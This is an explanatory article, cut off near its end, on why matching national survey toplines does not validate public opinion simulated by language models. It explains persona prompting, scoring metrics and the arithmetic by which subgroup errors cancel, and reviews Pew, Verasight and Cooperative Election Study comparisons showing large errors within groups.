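# Why matching national survey results does not validate public opinion simulated by language models

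## What is simulated public opinion, and what counts as a match with a real survey?

Simulated public opinion is a set of survey answers that a large language model produces in place of people. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. A researcher describes a person to the model, adds a survey question, and records the reply as if that person had given it. A model prompted this way is called a synthetic respondent, and producing a whole set of them to stand in for a human survey sample is called silicon sampling. Researchers judge the simulated answers against a human benchmark, which is a real survey that asked the same questions.

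By 2026 the practice had users well outside universities. PyMC Labs and the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive compared synthetic answers with 9,300 human responses to 57 surveys about personal-care products. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), the synthetic answers reproduced the human ranking of products by intention to buy at about 90% of the reliability that human surveys show when repeated. Political campaigns are interested too. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team concluded that a party might use a simulated focus group for internal brainstorming but not to decide whether to enter an alliance. Greenwood (2026) wrote in the campaign trade press, in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, that synthetic respondents may offer some useful predictions but differ fundamentally from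 human beings. Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, examined whether silicon samples can mimic the respondents of pre-election polls, using the US midterms as their case. The Pew Research Center, a large nonpartisan polling organization, does not use synthetic respondents. "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys," wrote Deane (2026) in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*.

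### Making a synthetic survey

The work starts with a list of people to imitate. Census tables can supply it, since they show how many women over 65 have a college degree, and so can an existing survey that has its respondents' ages, incomes and party loyalties on file. For each entry on the list the researcher writes a persona prompt, the text that tells the model whom to answer as. An invented example:

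> You are a 46-year-old white woman living in Ohio. You finished high school, your household earns about $55,000 a year, and you are an independent who leans Republican. How much confidence do you have in the news media: a great deal, a fair amount, not much, or none at all? Reply with one of the four options only.

The model replies, say, "Not much". The researcher records the answer and repeats this for every question and persona. Models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and some researchers run each persona many times. Researchers then weight the answers as pollsters do. If the list of personas has too few young men, for example, each young man on it counts for more. The weighted share giving each answer is the topline, the figure a newspaper would print.

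In a recent example, *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) simulated the 2,012 people in Singapore who had answered the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 27 of the survey's questions, on immigration and ethics, 30 times for each person, which made 60,360 synthetic respondents. Giving the model a few questions at a time took about 335 hours and cost $604. Putting all the questions into one prompt took 50 hours and cost $302, and the answers were at least as close to the human ones. Of the 75 preprints that Lam and colleagues reviewed, 66 used the slower method, partly out of habit and partly to stop one answer from influencing the next.

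Why bother with personas at all? A model's training text comes largely from the internet, and the people who write there are not a cross-section of any country. The paper that introduced silicon sampling, *Out of One, Many* (2022) by the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues, put the remedy in terms of probability. Let V be a vote and B a person's background. The national result is then

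P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

where the sum runs over all backgrounds. Left to itself, a model mixes backgrounds in whatever proportions its training text happened to contain. Drawing the personas from a nationally representative survey replaces those proportions with the real P(B). The correction stops there, however. P(V | B), how people of a given background vote, still comes from the model, and Argyle and colleagues made the method conditional on the model getting that part right.

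The persona in the Ohio prompt does not describe a specific person. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025) calls such demographic prompts the most common approach in earlier research. A digital twin copies one real person, whose profile and earlier answers go into the prompt, so a researcher can compare the reply with what that person actually said. Twins have performed poorly so far. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which they failed to replicate the views of the people they copied, and *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) presents Pew's own test, which found them poor at estimating the public mood. A researcher can also ask the model directly what percentage of American adults would choose each option. This request for a population distribution can produce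 a good topline without simulating any respondents.

### How the answer comes out of the model

Researchers use three main response formats to get answers from a model. In the first, the model chooses a single option, as in the Ohio prompt, and the researcher repeats the question and counts the answers. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) did this five times per question, so every estimated share had to be a multiple of 20%. In the second, stated probabilities, the model writes out the shares itself, for instance 70% trusting vaccines a lot and 20% somewhat. The third uses the model's internal token probabilities. Before a model prints anything, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A researcher with access to those numbers can take the ones for "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescale them to add up to 100%. The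 Colgate-Palmolive work used a variant in which the model replied in free text, which was then converted to a rating scale.

The formats give different results. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told a model how biased a coin was and had it simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated bias. The results were much closer when the model wrote out a run of 30 flips or stated the percentages. Token probabilities are also inaccurate on survey questions, where they concentrate on one or two options while real people's answers are more spread out.

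How much this matters for survey questions depends on how one measures distance, and the literature has several scores. Suppose, with invented figures, that the question about the news media produced these toplines:

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | None at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark | 10% | 30% | 35% | 25% |
| Synthetic respondents | 5% | 40% | 40% | 15% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

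The mean absolute error is the average gap, (5 + 10 + 5 + 10) / 4 = 7.5 percentage points. Total variation distance is half the sum of the gaps, 30 / 2 = 15 points, usually written as 0.15. This means 15% of the synthetic respondents would have to change their answer for the two rows to agree. Both scores use the same sum of gaps, but the mean absolute error divides it by the number of options, so an error of 7.5 points is a worse miss on a four-option question than on a yes-or-no question.

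Neither score accounts for how far apart the options are. If every human answered "a great deal", a model that always chose "a fair amount" would do as badly on total variation as one that always chose "none at all". *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average number of steps along the scale that people would have to move for the two sets of answers to match. The two models above would score 1 and 3, and the distance in the table is 0.20. The paper then divides the distance by its largest possible value (3 steps here) and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 0.93 for the table. That score looks excellent even though the synthetic sample is missing two in five of the people with no confidence at all.

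The response format strongly affects these scores. Across three sets of questions, Meister and colleagues found that GPT-4's average total variation distance from the human answers was 0.229 when it stated the distribution, 0.278 when it wrote a run of 30 answers, and 0.550 when they read its token probabilities. Giving every option an equal share, which takes no model, scored 0.363, so GPT-4 did better or much worse than an even split depending only on the format. *BehaviorBench* (2026) finds that most newer general-purpose models also come closer to the human distribution by stating it than by answering repeatedly as individuals, though models built specifically to predict human behavior tend to do the reverse. This is awkward for silicon sampling, because the format that scores best involves the least simulation. The format is also only one of many choices, so a reported match applies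 only to the particular combination used. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) studies four of these choices: the model, its setting for randomness or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and the way of sampling answers from the scale.

### How the national total became the usual test

*Out of One, Many* set a more demanding standard than much of the work that followed it. The paper examined whether GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, had "algorithmic fidelity", meaning the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in a range of human groups. It proposed four criteria as a minimum. Readers should be unable to tell generated answers from human ones. They should also be able to infer the persona's main features from an answer. The answer should follow naturally from the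 prompt in form, tone and content. And the relationships between ideas, demographics and behavior should match those in comparable human data. The criteria do not include a correct national total, and the paper called for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups before anyone relied on a model.

Argyle and colleagues built personas for GPT-3 from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters. How closely the overall results matched varied by year. GPT-3 put the Republican share of the two-party presidential vote at 39.1% in 2012, against 40.4% among the human respondents, at 43.2% against 47.7% in 2016, and at 47.2% against 41.2% in 2020. Argyle and colleagues relied more on the agreement between each synthetic voter and its human counterpart, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.94. This agreement held within most groups, except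 independents without a party leaning. They also compared how strongly pairs of survey answers were associated in the human and synthetic data, and found an average difference of only 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. The vote result is somewhat weaker evidence because the personas included party identification and ideology, which are almost enough to predict the vote. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Recalibrating the Compass*, cite later work in which performance dropped dramatically when such attributes were removed.

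Two collections of survey questions then made comparison routine. Santurkar and colleagues assembled OpinionQA, which contains 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls, with the answers of the US public as a whole and of 60 demographic groups. They tested nine models, first without any persona. On most topics, the models' answers differed from the general public's about as much as Democrats' answers differ from Republicans' on climate change. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers only modestly closer to that group's. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison across countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They compiled GlobalOpinionQA, which contains 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, and scored how similar one Anthropic model's answers to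 each question were to those from each country.

Durmus and colleagues found that naming a country moved the model's answers closer to that country's on average across all the questions, but this average hid at least one large error. Asked how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model put 73.9% on "morally unacceptable" and 0.5% on "morally acceptable". Among actual Russians, the figures were about 31% and 42.1%. Durmus and colleagues also conceded in a footnote that averaging over a country ignores the large differences of opinion inside it, and called this a necessary simplification.

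According to Peng and Yang, early studies focused on presidential elections, party and ideology, partly because two large surveys of American voters, the ANES and the Cooperative Election Study, provided good benchmarks. Researchers often checked whether synthetic answers came close to the national averages in those surveys, and they came to treat this kind of agreement, called an aggregate match, as validation. Peng and Yang consider it insufficient because it hides how poorly models reproduce the diversity of opinion within groups. Researchers kept relying on it even though OpinionQA has provided figures for 60 groups since 2023. Some defend the test, with some justification, for uses that need only the overall figure.

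### Four levels of checking

A researcher can compare a synthetic survey with its human benchmark at four levels. The first requires only published totals, while the other three require more detailed data.

| Level | What the researcher compares | What the benchmark must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Topline | The share of the whole sample giving each answer | National totals |
| Subgroup | The same shares within each group, such as Black adults or rural Republicans | Totals by group, with enough people in each |
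| Joint structure | How answers to different questions go together within the same person | Every respondent's full set of answers |
| Individual | One synthetic respondent's answers with those of one real person | That person's answers, kept out of the prompt |

Subgroup error is calculated the same way as before, as the gap in percentage points within one group. Joint structure is how each person's answers to different questions go together. People who favor one policy tend to favor certain others, and a pollster looking for voters who support both higher taxes and stricter immigration rules needs those combinations to be right. In the common procedure, the model answers each question in a fresh session. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) point out in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* that, among synthetic respondents who share a persona, this pairs each respondent's answers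 to different questions at random. Lam and colleagues observe that a silicon sample could get every average right and still combine the answers into a pattern of opinion unlike that of any human population.

Kumagae and Kaneko sort existing evaluations into those that score individual answers, those that compare the distribution of answers to each question, and those that compare correlations between questions. They add a check that measures how far each real person's full set of answers is from the closest synthetic set. This check belongs with tests of joint structure, or how answers to different questions fit together, because no synthetic respondent is assigned to a particular person.

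If a simulation gets every group's figure right and weights the groups correctly, its topline must also be right. But a correct topline places almost no restriction on the group figures, so they can still be wrong.

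## How can the national figure be right when the figures for groups are wrong?

A national percentage is an average of the percentages within groups, with each group counting in proportion to its size. Take an invented country with three groups, which make up 60%, 27% and 13% of its adults. A survey finds that 40% of the largest group, 60% of the middle group and 80% of the smallest group support some policy. National support is then

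0.60 × 40 + 0.27 × 60 + 0.13 × 80 = 24.0 + 16.2 + 10.4 = 50.6%.

Now suppose that a synthetic sample has the same mix of groups, but the model puts support at 45% in the largest group and 56.9% in the smallest. It gets the middle group right. The topline is

0.60 × 45 + 0.27 × 60 + 0.13 × 56.9 = 27.0 + 16.2 + 7.4 = 50.6%.

The national figures match to the decimal, yet the model overstates support in the majority by 5 points and understates it in the smallest group by 23. These errors each shift the national figure by 3 points in opposite directions, so they cancel out. A campaign relying on this sample would think the smallest group was lukewarm about a policy that four in five of its members support.

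Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, call this weighted sum the accounting identity. It holds exactly for any population divided into groups that do not overlap. With three groups, it is one equation with three unknowns, so many different sets of group figures give the same total. Asking more questions does not help, because each new question adds one equation and three unknowns.

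A correct national figure puts only loose limits on the group figures. The method of bounds, a technique from 1953, finds the lowest and highest group figures that a known total permits. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) describes and extends it. Suppose that national support for a policy is 50.6% and that one group makes up 60% of the population. If everyone outside that majority supports the policy, they contribute 40 points, and the majority must supply the other 10.6, which requires 17.7% of its members to support the policy. If nobody outside the majority supports it, 84.3% of the majority must. Even an exactly correct national figure therefore allows support in the largest group to be anywhere from 17.7% to 84.3%. Support in each of the other two groups could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

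The identity applies to one set of answers at a time, and a language model can produce different national figures depending on how detailed the personas are. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, asked GPT-4 about abortion using personas of increasing detail. When the personas specified no more than sex, race and education, the dominant answer was that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. Adding religion changed the dominant answer to permitting abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. In a human survey, the answers of detailed groups always add up to those of the broader groups, a property that Li and colleagues call structural consistency. If a model's answers lack this property, a match with simple personas is no evidence about the answers that more detailed personas would give.

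### How large a group error fits inside a small topline error?

Let w be a group's share of the population and e the error in that group, meaning the synthetic figure minus the human one. If the two samples have the same mix of groups, the topline error is the sum of w × e over all groups. Positive and negative errors offset each other in that sum. If every error counts as positive, nothing can offset anything, so

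|Σ w × e| ≤ Σ w × |e|.

The topline error can never exceed the weighted average of the subgroup errors, and the two are equal only when no two groups have errors in opposite directions. In the example, the topline error is 0 and the average subgroup error is 6 points. A large topline error is therefore a reasonable basis for rejecting a simulation, since if the topline is 8 points off, at least one group is off by 8 points or more. But an accurate topline does not imply that the group figures are accurate.

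The same inequality holds for the total variation and Wasserstein distances. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports a distance of 0.17 between a simulator's output and the human data for all 1,392 respondents, but 0.27 among conservatives, 0.22 among independents and 0.31 among liberals. Part of the difference may be noise, because such distances tend to be larger in smaller samples. When the same people were divided by gender, the distances were 0.16 and 0.20, so a researcher who checked only men and women would have seen little sign of a problem.

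A large error in a small group can go unnoticed even if no other error offsets it. If only one group is wrong, the error in the national figure is w × e, where w is the group's share of the population and e is the error in that group. A national figure that is 2 points off therefore allows an error of 2 / 0.13, or about 15 points, in a group that makes up 13% of the population. In a group that makes up 2%, it allows an error of 100 points, the largest possible.

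Many groups that researchers care about are this small. The table uses the unweighted shares that Li and colleagues report for 6,475 respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies. Each row assumes that the model is right about everyone else.

| Group | Share of respondents | Error in the group that moves the topline by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| White, non-Hispanic | 76.2% | 2.6 points |
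| Hispanic | 9.5% | 21 points |
| Black, non-Hispanic | 5.6% | 36 points |
| Asian or Pacific Islander, non-Hispanic | 4.1% | 49 points |
| Jewish | 2.9% | 70 points |
| Native American or other race, non-Hispanic | 1.7% | No error is large enough |
| Muslim | 0.7% | No error is large enough |

If a model gave every Muslim respondent the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, the national figure would move by at most 0.7 percentage points. The survey included only 46 Muslims, so it is also a weak benchmark for that group. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) warn in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* that thirty human respondents from a group are too few to support a strong claim that a simulation of that group is valid or invalid.

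### Stretching and shrinking the differences between groups

A whole family of errors leaves the topline exactly where it was. In the example, the three groups differ from the national figure by −10.6, +9.4 and +29.4 points. Weighted by group size, these distances add up to zero, as distances from an average always do. Multiply all of them by the same factor k and they still add up to zero. So if a model replaces each group's true figure with

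national figure + k × (group figure − national figure),

the topline does not change, whatever k is.

| Factor k | Largest group (60%) | Middle group (27%) | Smallest group (13%) | Topline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the human survey) | 40.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 50.6% |
| 0.5 | 45.3% | 55.3% | 65.3% | 50.6% |
| 0 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 50.6% | 50.6% |
| 1.5 | 34.7% | 64.7% | 94.7% | 50.6% |
| −1 | 61.2% | 41.2% | 21.2% | 50.6% |

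A factor between 0 and 1 makes the groups look more alike than they are (compression), and a factor above 1 makes them look more different (exaggeration). At 0, the personas have no effect and every group gives the national answer. At −1, the model reverses the order of the groups, so the policy's strongest supporters appear as its strongest opponents. All five rows would pass a test of the national figure alone.

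Each group's error is its distance from the national figure multiplied by the difference between k and 1, so the errors are largest for the groups whose opinions are most distinctive. When k is 1.5, the errors are 5.3, 4.7 and 14.7 points. Small groups are especially prone to large errors, because a large group makes up much of the national average and so cannot be very far from it. Real models do not apply the same factor to every group, but they can distort group differences in similar ways. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found models that inflated the gaps between groups roughly two- to fourfold, which a measure of overall agreement cannot detect.

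### The ecological fallacy and the fairness of average accuracy

Social scientists have known about a similar problem since 1950, when Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* examined the common practice of using figures for areas to draw conclusions about the people living in them. In the 1930 US census, 9.9% of foreign-born people over the age of nine were illiterate, against 3.1% of the native-born, so the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was positive, at 0.118. Across the country's nine regions, however, the correlation between the percentage of immigrants and the percentage of illiterates was −0.619, because immigrants had settled mostly in regions with low illiteracy. Anyone who had only the regional figures would have concluded that immigrants were more likely to be literate than the native-born.

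Robinson traced the discrepancy to the structure of the tables. The total numbers of foreign-born people and illiterate people in a region do not determine how many people are both, because many different breakdowns fit the same totals. Inferring the behavior of individuals or groups from such totals became known as the ecological fallacy.

Kuriwaki and McCartan give an example from the 1968 presidential election. In North Carolina, the segregationist candidate George Wallace did best in counties with larger Black populations, where his white support was highest. Only 0.3% of the Black voters in an academic survey of the former Confederate states reported voting for him, but someone who saw only the county totals might conclude that Black voters favored him. Statisticians have developed more than twenty methods for estimating group figures from area totals. Kuriwaki and McCartan tested several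 of them on data for which they knew the right answer, and all tended to overestimate how much racial groups differed in their voting.

Someone who validates a synthetic sample by its topline makes a similar inference about errors instead of votes. They conclude from a small topline error that the errors for groups must also be small. This inference rests on even less information than the one about North Carolina, because election analysts have a total for every county, while a topline is a single total for the whole country.

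Machine-learning researchers reached the same conclusion by asking whether a program works equally well for everyone. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. All three were much less accurate for dark-skinned women than for dark-skinned men or light-skinned people of either sex, as *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) recounts. In medicine, *KAISEN* (2026) points out that a model predicting patients' risks can perform well overall while its rate of missed cases differs sharply between groups.

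Choosing the model with the better average can mean choosing one that is much less accurate for some groups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier to tell blond hair from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. It was right 94.8% of the time overall, but only 41.1% of the time in the group where it did worst. The smallest group, blond men, made up less than 1% of the training photographs. A different training method raised accuracy in the worst group to 86.7% but lowered overall accuracy to 93.5%.

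A matching topline is weaker evidence than high average accuracy, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a topline. They can't cancel out in a classifier's average accuracy, since every wrong answer lowers it. An average accuracy of 100% would therefore mean that every group was right, while a topline error of zero is compatible with every row of the table of factors above.

### Is exact cancellation too much of a coincidence?

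A defender of aggregate validation can accept this arithmetic and still find the opening example far-fetched, because it needs errors of +3 and −3 points to cancel exactly. That might happen once, they would argue, but surely not on question after question.

If a group is small, the national figure can look right even when no other error offsets the group's. Suppose that the model in the example gets the majority exactly right and keeps its 23-point error in the smallest group. With nothing to offset that error, the topline falls from 50.6% to 47.6%. But a human poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so many researchers would still accept this as a match. For a group of 2%, the same error would move the topline by less than half a point.

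Compression does not depend on luck either. Kutzner and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that simulates populations, note that a model may learn national figures directly, for example from published polls in its training data, without learning how groups differ. If it then gives every persona the national answer, its errors cancel on every question, because the groups' differences from their average always add up to zero. We should expect such a model to match national results on many questions in a row.

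Large errors also offset each other in the real world. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022), the 2020 census missed the national population by an estimated 0.24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet it undercounted Black people by 3.30%, Hispanic people by 4.99% and American Indians living on reservations by 5.64%, while it overcounted non-Hispanic white people by 1.64% and Asian people by 2.62%. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) adds that the total was also close in 2010 and that the differences between groups grew between the two counts, which a check of the totals alone would have missed.

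The objection has some force for a large majority. White respondents made up 76% of the sample in the 2020 election survey. If a model's figure for them were 10 points too high, that error alone would raise the national figure by almost 8 points. To cancel this, the errors among everyone else would have to average about 32 points in the opposite direction. Close matches on many unrelated questions are therefore some evidence that the model is not wildly wrong about the majority. But they are almost no evidence about a group that makes up 2% of the sample, because even large errors for that group would barely change the national figures.

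## How large are the errors within groups when the national figure is close?

In September 2026, Smith and five colleagues at the Pew Research Center compared the answers of digital twins with high-quality human polls. The twins estimated overall opinion poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

A chapter of the same study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), also found that the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. A nearly universal answer limits how much any sizable group can disagree. If 98% of a sample choose an option, then at least about 85% of any group that makes up 13% of the sample must have chosen it, whatever the group's real members think. Pew's Courtney Kennedy described similar problems in May, according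 to *Pew Research warns AI generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). She said research on AI-generated polls had found stereotyped groups, trouble reflecting Republican views and too little disagreement.

Pew's twins did badly overall, so they can't show how large the errors within groups are when the national figure is close. The survey company Verasight has published several studies in which the national figure was close and the same data gave figures for groups. Verasight sells access to a panel of human respondents, so it has a commercial interest in finding fault with a cheaper substitute. But it publishes its prompts, and some of its results are favorable to synthetic samples.

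### Trump approval among 1,500 Americans

*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) used a June 2025 Verasight survey of 1,500 American adults. Each persona prompt gave one respondent's age, gender, race, education, income, state, ideology and party. Several OpenAI models then answered the survey's question about Donald Trump's performance as president. The average topline error ranged from 4 to 23 points, depending on the model. The small, older GPT-4o mini did best, ahead of o3 and GPT-5.

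The best model's topline looks tolerable. It had 39% of adults approving of Trump, against 42% in the human survey. The figures for groups were much further off:

| Group | Disapprove of Trump, human | Disapprove of Trump, synthetic | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 55% | 60% | +5 points |
| Young people | 68% | 76% | +8 points |
| Black respondents | 70% | 85% | +15 points |
| Respondents of another race | 60% | 40% | −20 points |

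The model made Black and young respondents too critical of Trump and people in the "other race" category too favorable toward him, so these errors partly offset each other in the total. The figure for Hispanic respondents was only 4 points off. At the individual level, about one in five people who disapproved of Trump had a synthetic counterpart who approved, but mistakes in the other direction offset many of these.

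The error averaged 8 points across the demographic groups, twice the topline error. Later Verasight summaries put it higher, at more than 10 points in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025) and at an average of 10 in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026). The 8-point figure appears in the original report and in the summary that the website FlowingData quoted, so it is the better one to use.

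Trump approval is also an easy question for a model, because pollsters ask it constantly and party loyalty nearly determines the answer. Morris also asked a less familiar question, whether to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes. Among the human respondents, 28% were in favor, 43% were opposed and 29% did not know. The synthetic sample's overall result had the wrong side ahead, with 59% in favor, 41% opposed and nobody undecided.

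Accuracy on one question was a poor guide to accuracy on another, even among political questions. In the second Verasight study, Morris and colleagues added people's actual voting history, their view of Trump's tariffs and an instruction to reason step by step. They compared four setups on three questions, and a different setup was the most accurate on each. The one that came within a point of the human result on voting for Congress was the worst on Trump approval. With GPT-5 and all the extra information, the error on immigration was 11.3 points. Morris and Leff later compared GPT-5.2's simulated answers with those of 2,000 people on 52 questions from many fields. The average topline error was 14.5 points, ranging from 12.1 for politics to 23.4 for health care.

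### How much of the error is noise in the human survey?

Human figures for small groups are uncertain too, so a defender of synthetic samples can fairly ask whether the model is wrong or the survey is. A group that makes up 13% of a survey of 1,500 has about 195 members. For a percentage near 50, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n),

where n is the number of people in the group. For 195 people this gives 7 points in either direction. The true margin is usually somewhat wider, partly because weighting makes some respondents count for more than others. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports a margin of 1.6 points for a survey of 5,119 people, where the formula gives 1.4. The last column below widens every margin in the same proportion, by about 17%.

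| Share of a survey of 1,500 | People | Margin by the formula | Wider margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,500 | 2.5 points | 3 points |
| 13% | 195 | 7 points | 8 points |
| 5% | 75 | 11 points | 13 points |
| 2% | 30 | 18 points | 21 points |
| 1% | 15 | 25 points | 30 points |

If Black respondents made up about 13% of Verasight's sample, chance would rarely produce a 15-point error, which is nearly twice the wider margin of error. The 20-point error for respondents of another race is also unlikely to be due to chance, unless the sample included fewer than about 33 of them. Verasight also reports errors of up to 30 points for the smallest groups, but these are weak evidence because, in a group of 15 people, chance in the human survey alone could produce an error that large.

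Morris chose these groups as illustrations, so the average error of 8 points is a better guide than any of them. In a group of 195, random error in the human figure averages roughly 3 points. Because independent errors combine through their squares, removing those 3 points from the average of 8 leaves about √(8² − 3²) = 7.4 points. In groups of 75, random error averages about 5 points, which still leaves about 6. Random error therefore explains a modest part of the average error, though it can explain nearly all of the most striking one.

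The calculation probably overestimates how much the real and synthetic samples would differ by chance. Each synthetic respondent had the party and ideology of a real member of the survey sample. If the survey happened to reach unusually many conservative Black people, the synthetic sample also had unusually many, so that excess would not show up as a difference between the samples.

A survey can also be wrong for reasons other than chance. For example, people who join a survey panel may differ from those who never do. Answers to a few questions can be checked against official records. To measure errors in human online samples, Pew Research Center (2023) could compare the share who reported voting for Trump in 2020 with the official 47%. There is no official record of how Black Americans feel about a sitting president, so if Verasight's panel is unrepresentative on that question, the panel's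 error will be mistaken for the model's.

### Twins with census records and predicted politics

The fourth Verasight experiment had a larger human benchmark. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) tried to build the strongest synthetic poll they could. They drew 1,000 records of adult citizens from the American Community Survey, a large government survey that covers age, income, education and location but not politics. They then trained statistical models on about 15,000 Verasight interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, financial outlook and news habits. Finally, they gave GPT-5.4 each profile and had it estimate how likely that person was to give each possible answer to 16 questions.

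Verasight calls these profiles digital twins, but each one combines a real census record with opinions predicted by a statistical model, so no real person's answers exist to compare it with. The method is closer to ordinary silicon sampling with richer personas.

The synthetic poll's national figures were close on two questions, with an average error of 2.1 points on Trump approval and 1.8 on which party's candidate people would vote for in the 2026 congressional elections. These errors were close to those of a human poll of 1,000 people, which Morris and colleagues estimated by repeatedly drawing samples of that size from their own survey data. Across all 16 questions, the average error in the national figures was 6.6 points, and the largest was 12.8, on how much people had heard about the American strike on Venezuela in January 2026.

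The errors within groups were larger, above all within the parties:

| Group | Average error over 16 questions |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.6 points |
| Education groups | 7.6 to 9.6 points |
| Independents | 10.4 points |
| Republicans | 11.7 points |
| Democrats | 13.8 points |

The synthetic Republicans were not conservative enough and the synthetic Democrats were not liberal enough. This compression has little effect on the topline because the two errors largely offset each other. But the table averages over all 16 questions, so it does not show how large the party errors were on the two questions with excellent toplines.

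Sampling noise can't explain errors this large. The human figures came from a pool of ten surveys. Even if a question appeared in only one of them, about 1,500 people would have been asked it. For a party that made up a third of that sample, the margin of error would be about 5 points and the average random error about 2. Noise in the synthetic figures was also negligible. Raising the number of profiles from 500 to 5,000 moved the average topline error from 6.8 to 6.7 points, and the average error by party stayed near 11.

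The language model may not have caused all of the error. Morris and colleagues attribute about 3.6 of the 6.6 points to the predicted politics and the other 3 to GPT-5.4's answers. Separate models predicted each person's party, ideology and past vote, so some profiles may combine them in ways that are rare among real people. A sample with too many liberal Republicans, for example, would make the parties look alike even before GPT-5.4 answered any questions. The party figures are therefore a fair test of the whole procedure, which is what a customer would buy, but they don't isolate the language model's errors.

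### Thirty policy questions and 17,673 people

The best answer to the objection about noise comes from a much larger survey. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, a working draft from January 2026, Shor, Kennedy and Austin simulated the respondents of the 2021 Cooperative Election Study on 30 policy issues, including abortion, guns, immigration and trade. The abstract gives the number of language models as 18, but the tables list about 30. The survey had 17,673 respondents. For the 4,804 Republicans among them, the formula gives a margin of error of only 1.4 points.

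The table shows the median error over the 30 issues for six of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.7 | 11.8 | 15.2 | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.4 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.9 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 29.2 |
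| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |

All six models do much worse on Republicans than on the country as a whole. Republicans had the largest error of the three groups in every model that Shor and colleagues list except GPT-5 mini. On the typical issue, Grok's national figure was off by 6.5 points and its figure for Republicans by 30. Ranking the models by the accuracy of their national figures would put Grok first and GPT-5 mini last, even though GPT-5 mini had the smallest error of the six on Republicans.

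Newer models were not reliably better here. Gemini 3 Flash matched its predecessor on the national figure but made larger errors for both Democrats and Republicans. More capable models have come out since and may do better.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the draft reports an average error of 17.6 points for Democrats, 16.7 for independents and 29.5 for Republicans. The average across the three groups, weighted by their size, was 20.6 points. The average error in the national figure was 10.3 points, so half of the error within groups canceled out.

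The figures only partly support Shor and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy falls substantially for rare combinations such as Black Republicans. The average error for Black Republicans was 26.9 points, slightly smaller than for Republicans overall. But GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted the majority's side correctly on only 15 of the 30 issues for Black Republicans, against 24 for all Republicans. The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, so the margin of error is about 9 points, and on closely divided issues the majority in the sample could be due to chance. The evidence is firmer for the 1,682 Black Democrats, for whom the average error was 20.8 points, compared with 16.5 for white Democrats. Shor and colleagues also find that the models relied heavily on the party named in the persona, which may partly explain why particular groups fare worse.

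### The same people, the same question, a different total

Shor and colleagues also tested whether the topline is a fixed quantity, as it appears to be in all these comparisons. For 200 respondents, they shuffled the order in which the prompt listed demographic traits and ideology, without changing the wording. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the 30 questions under 100 different orders.

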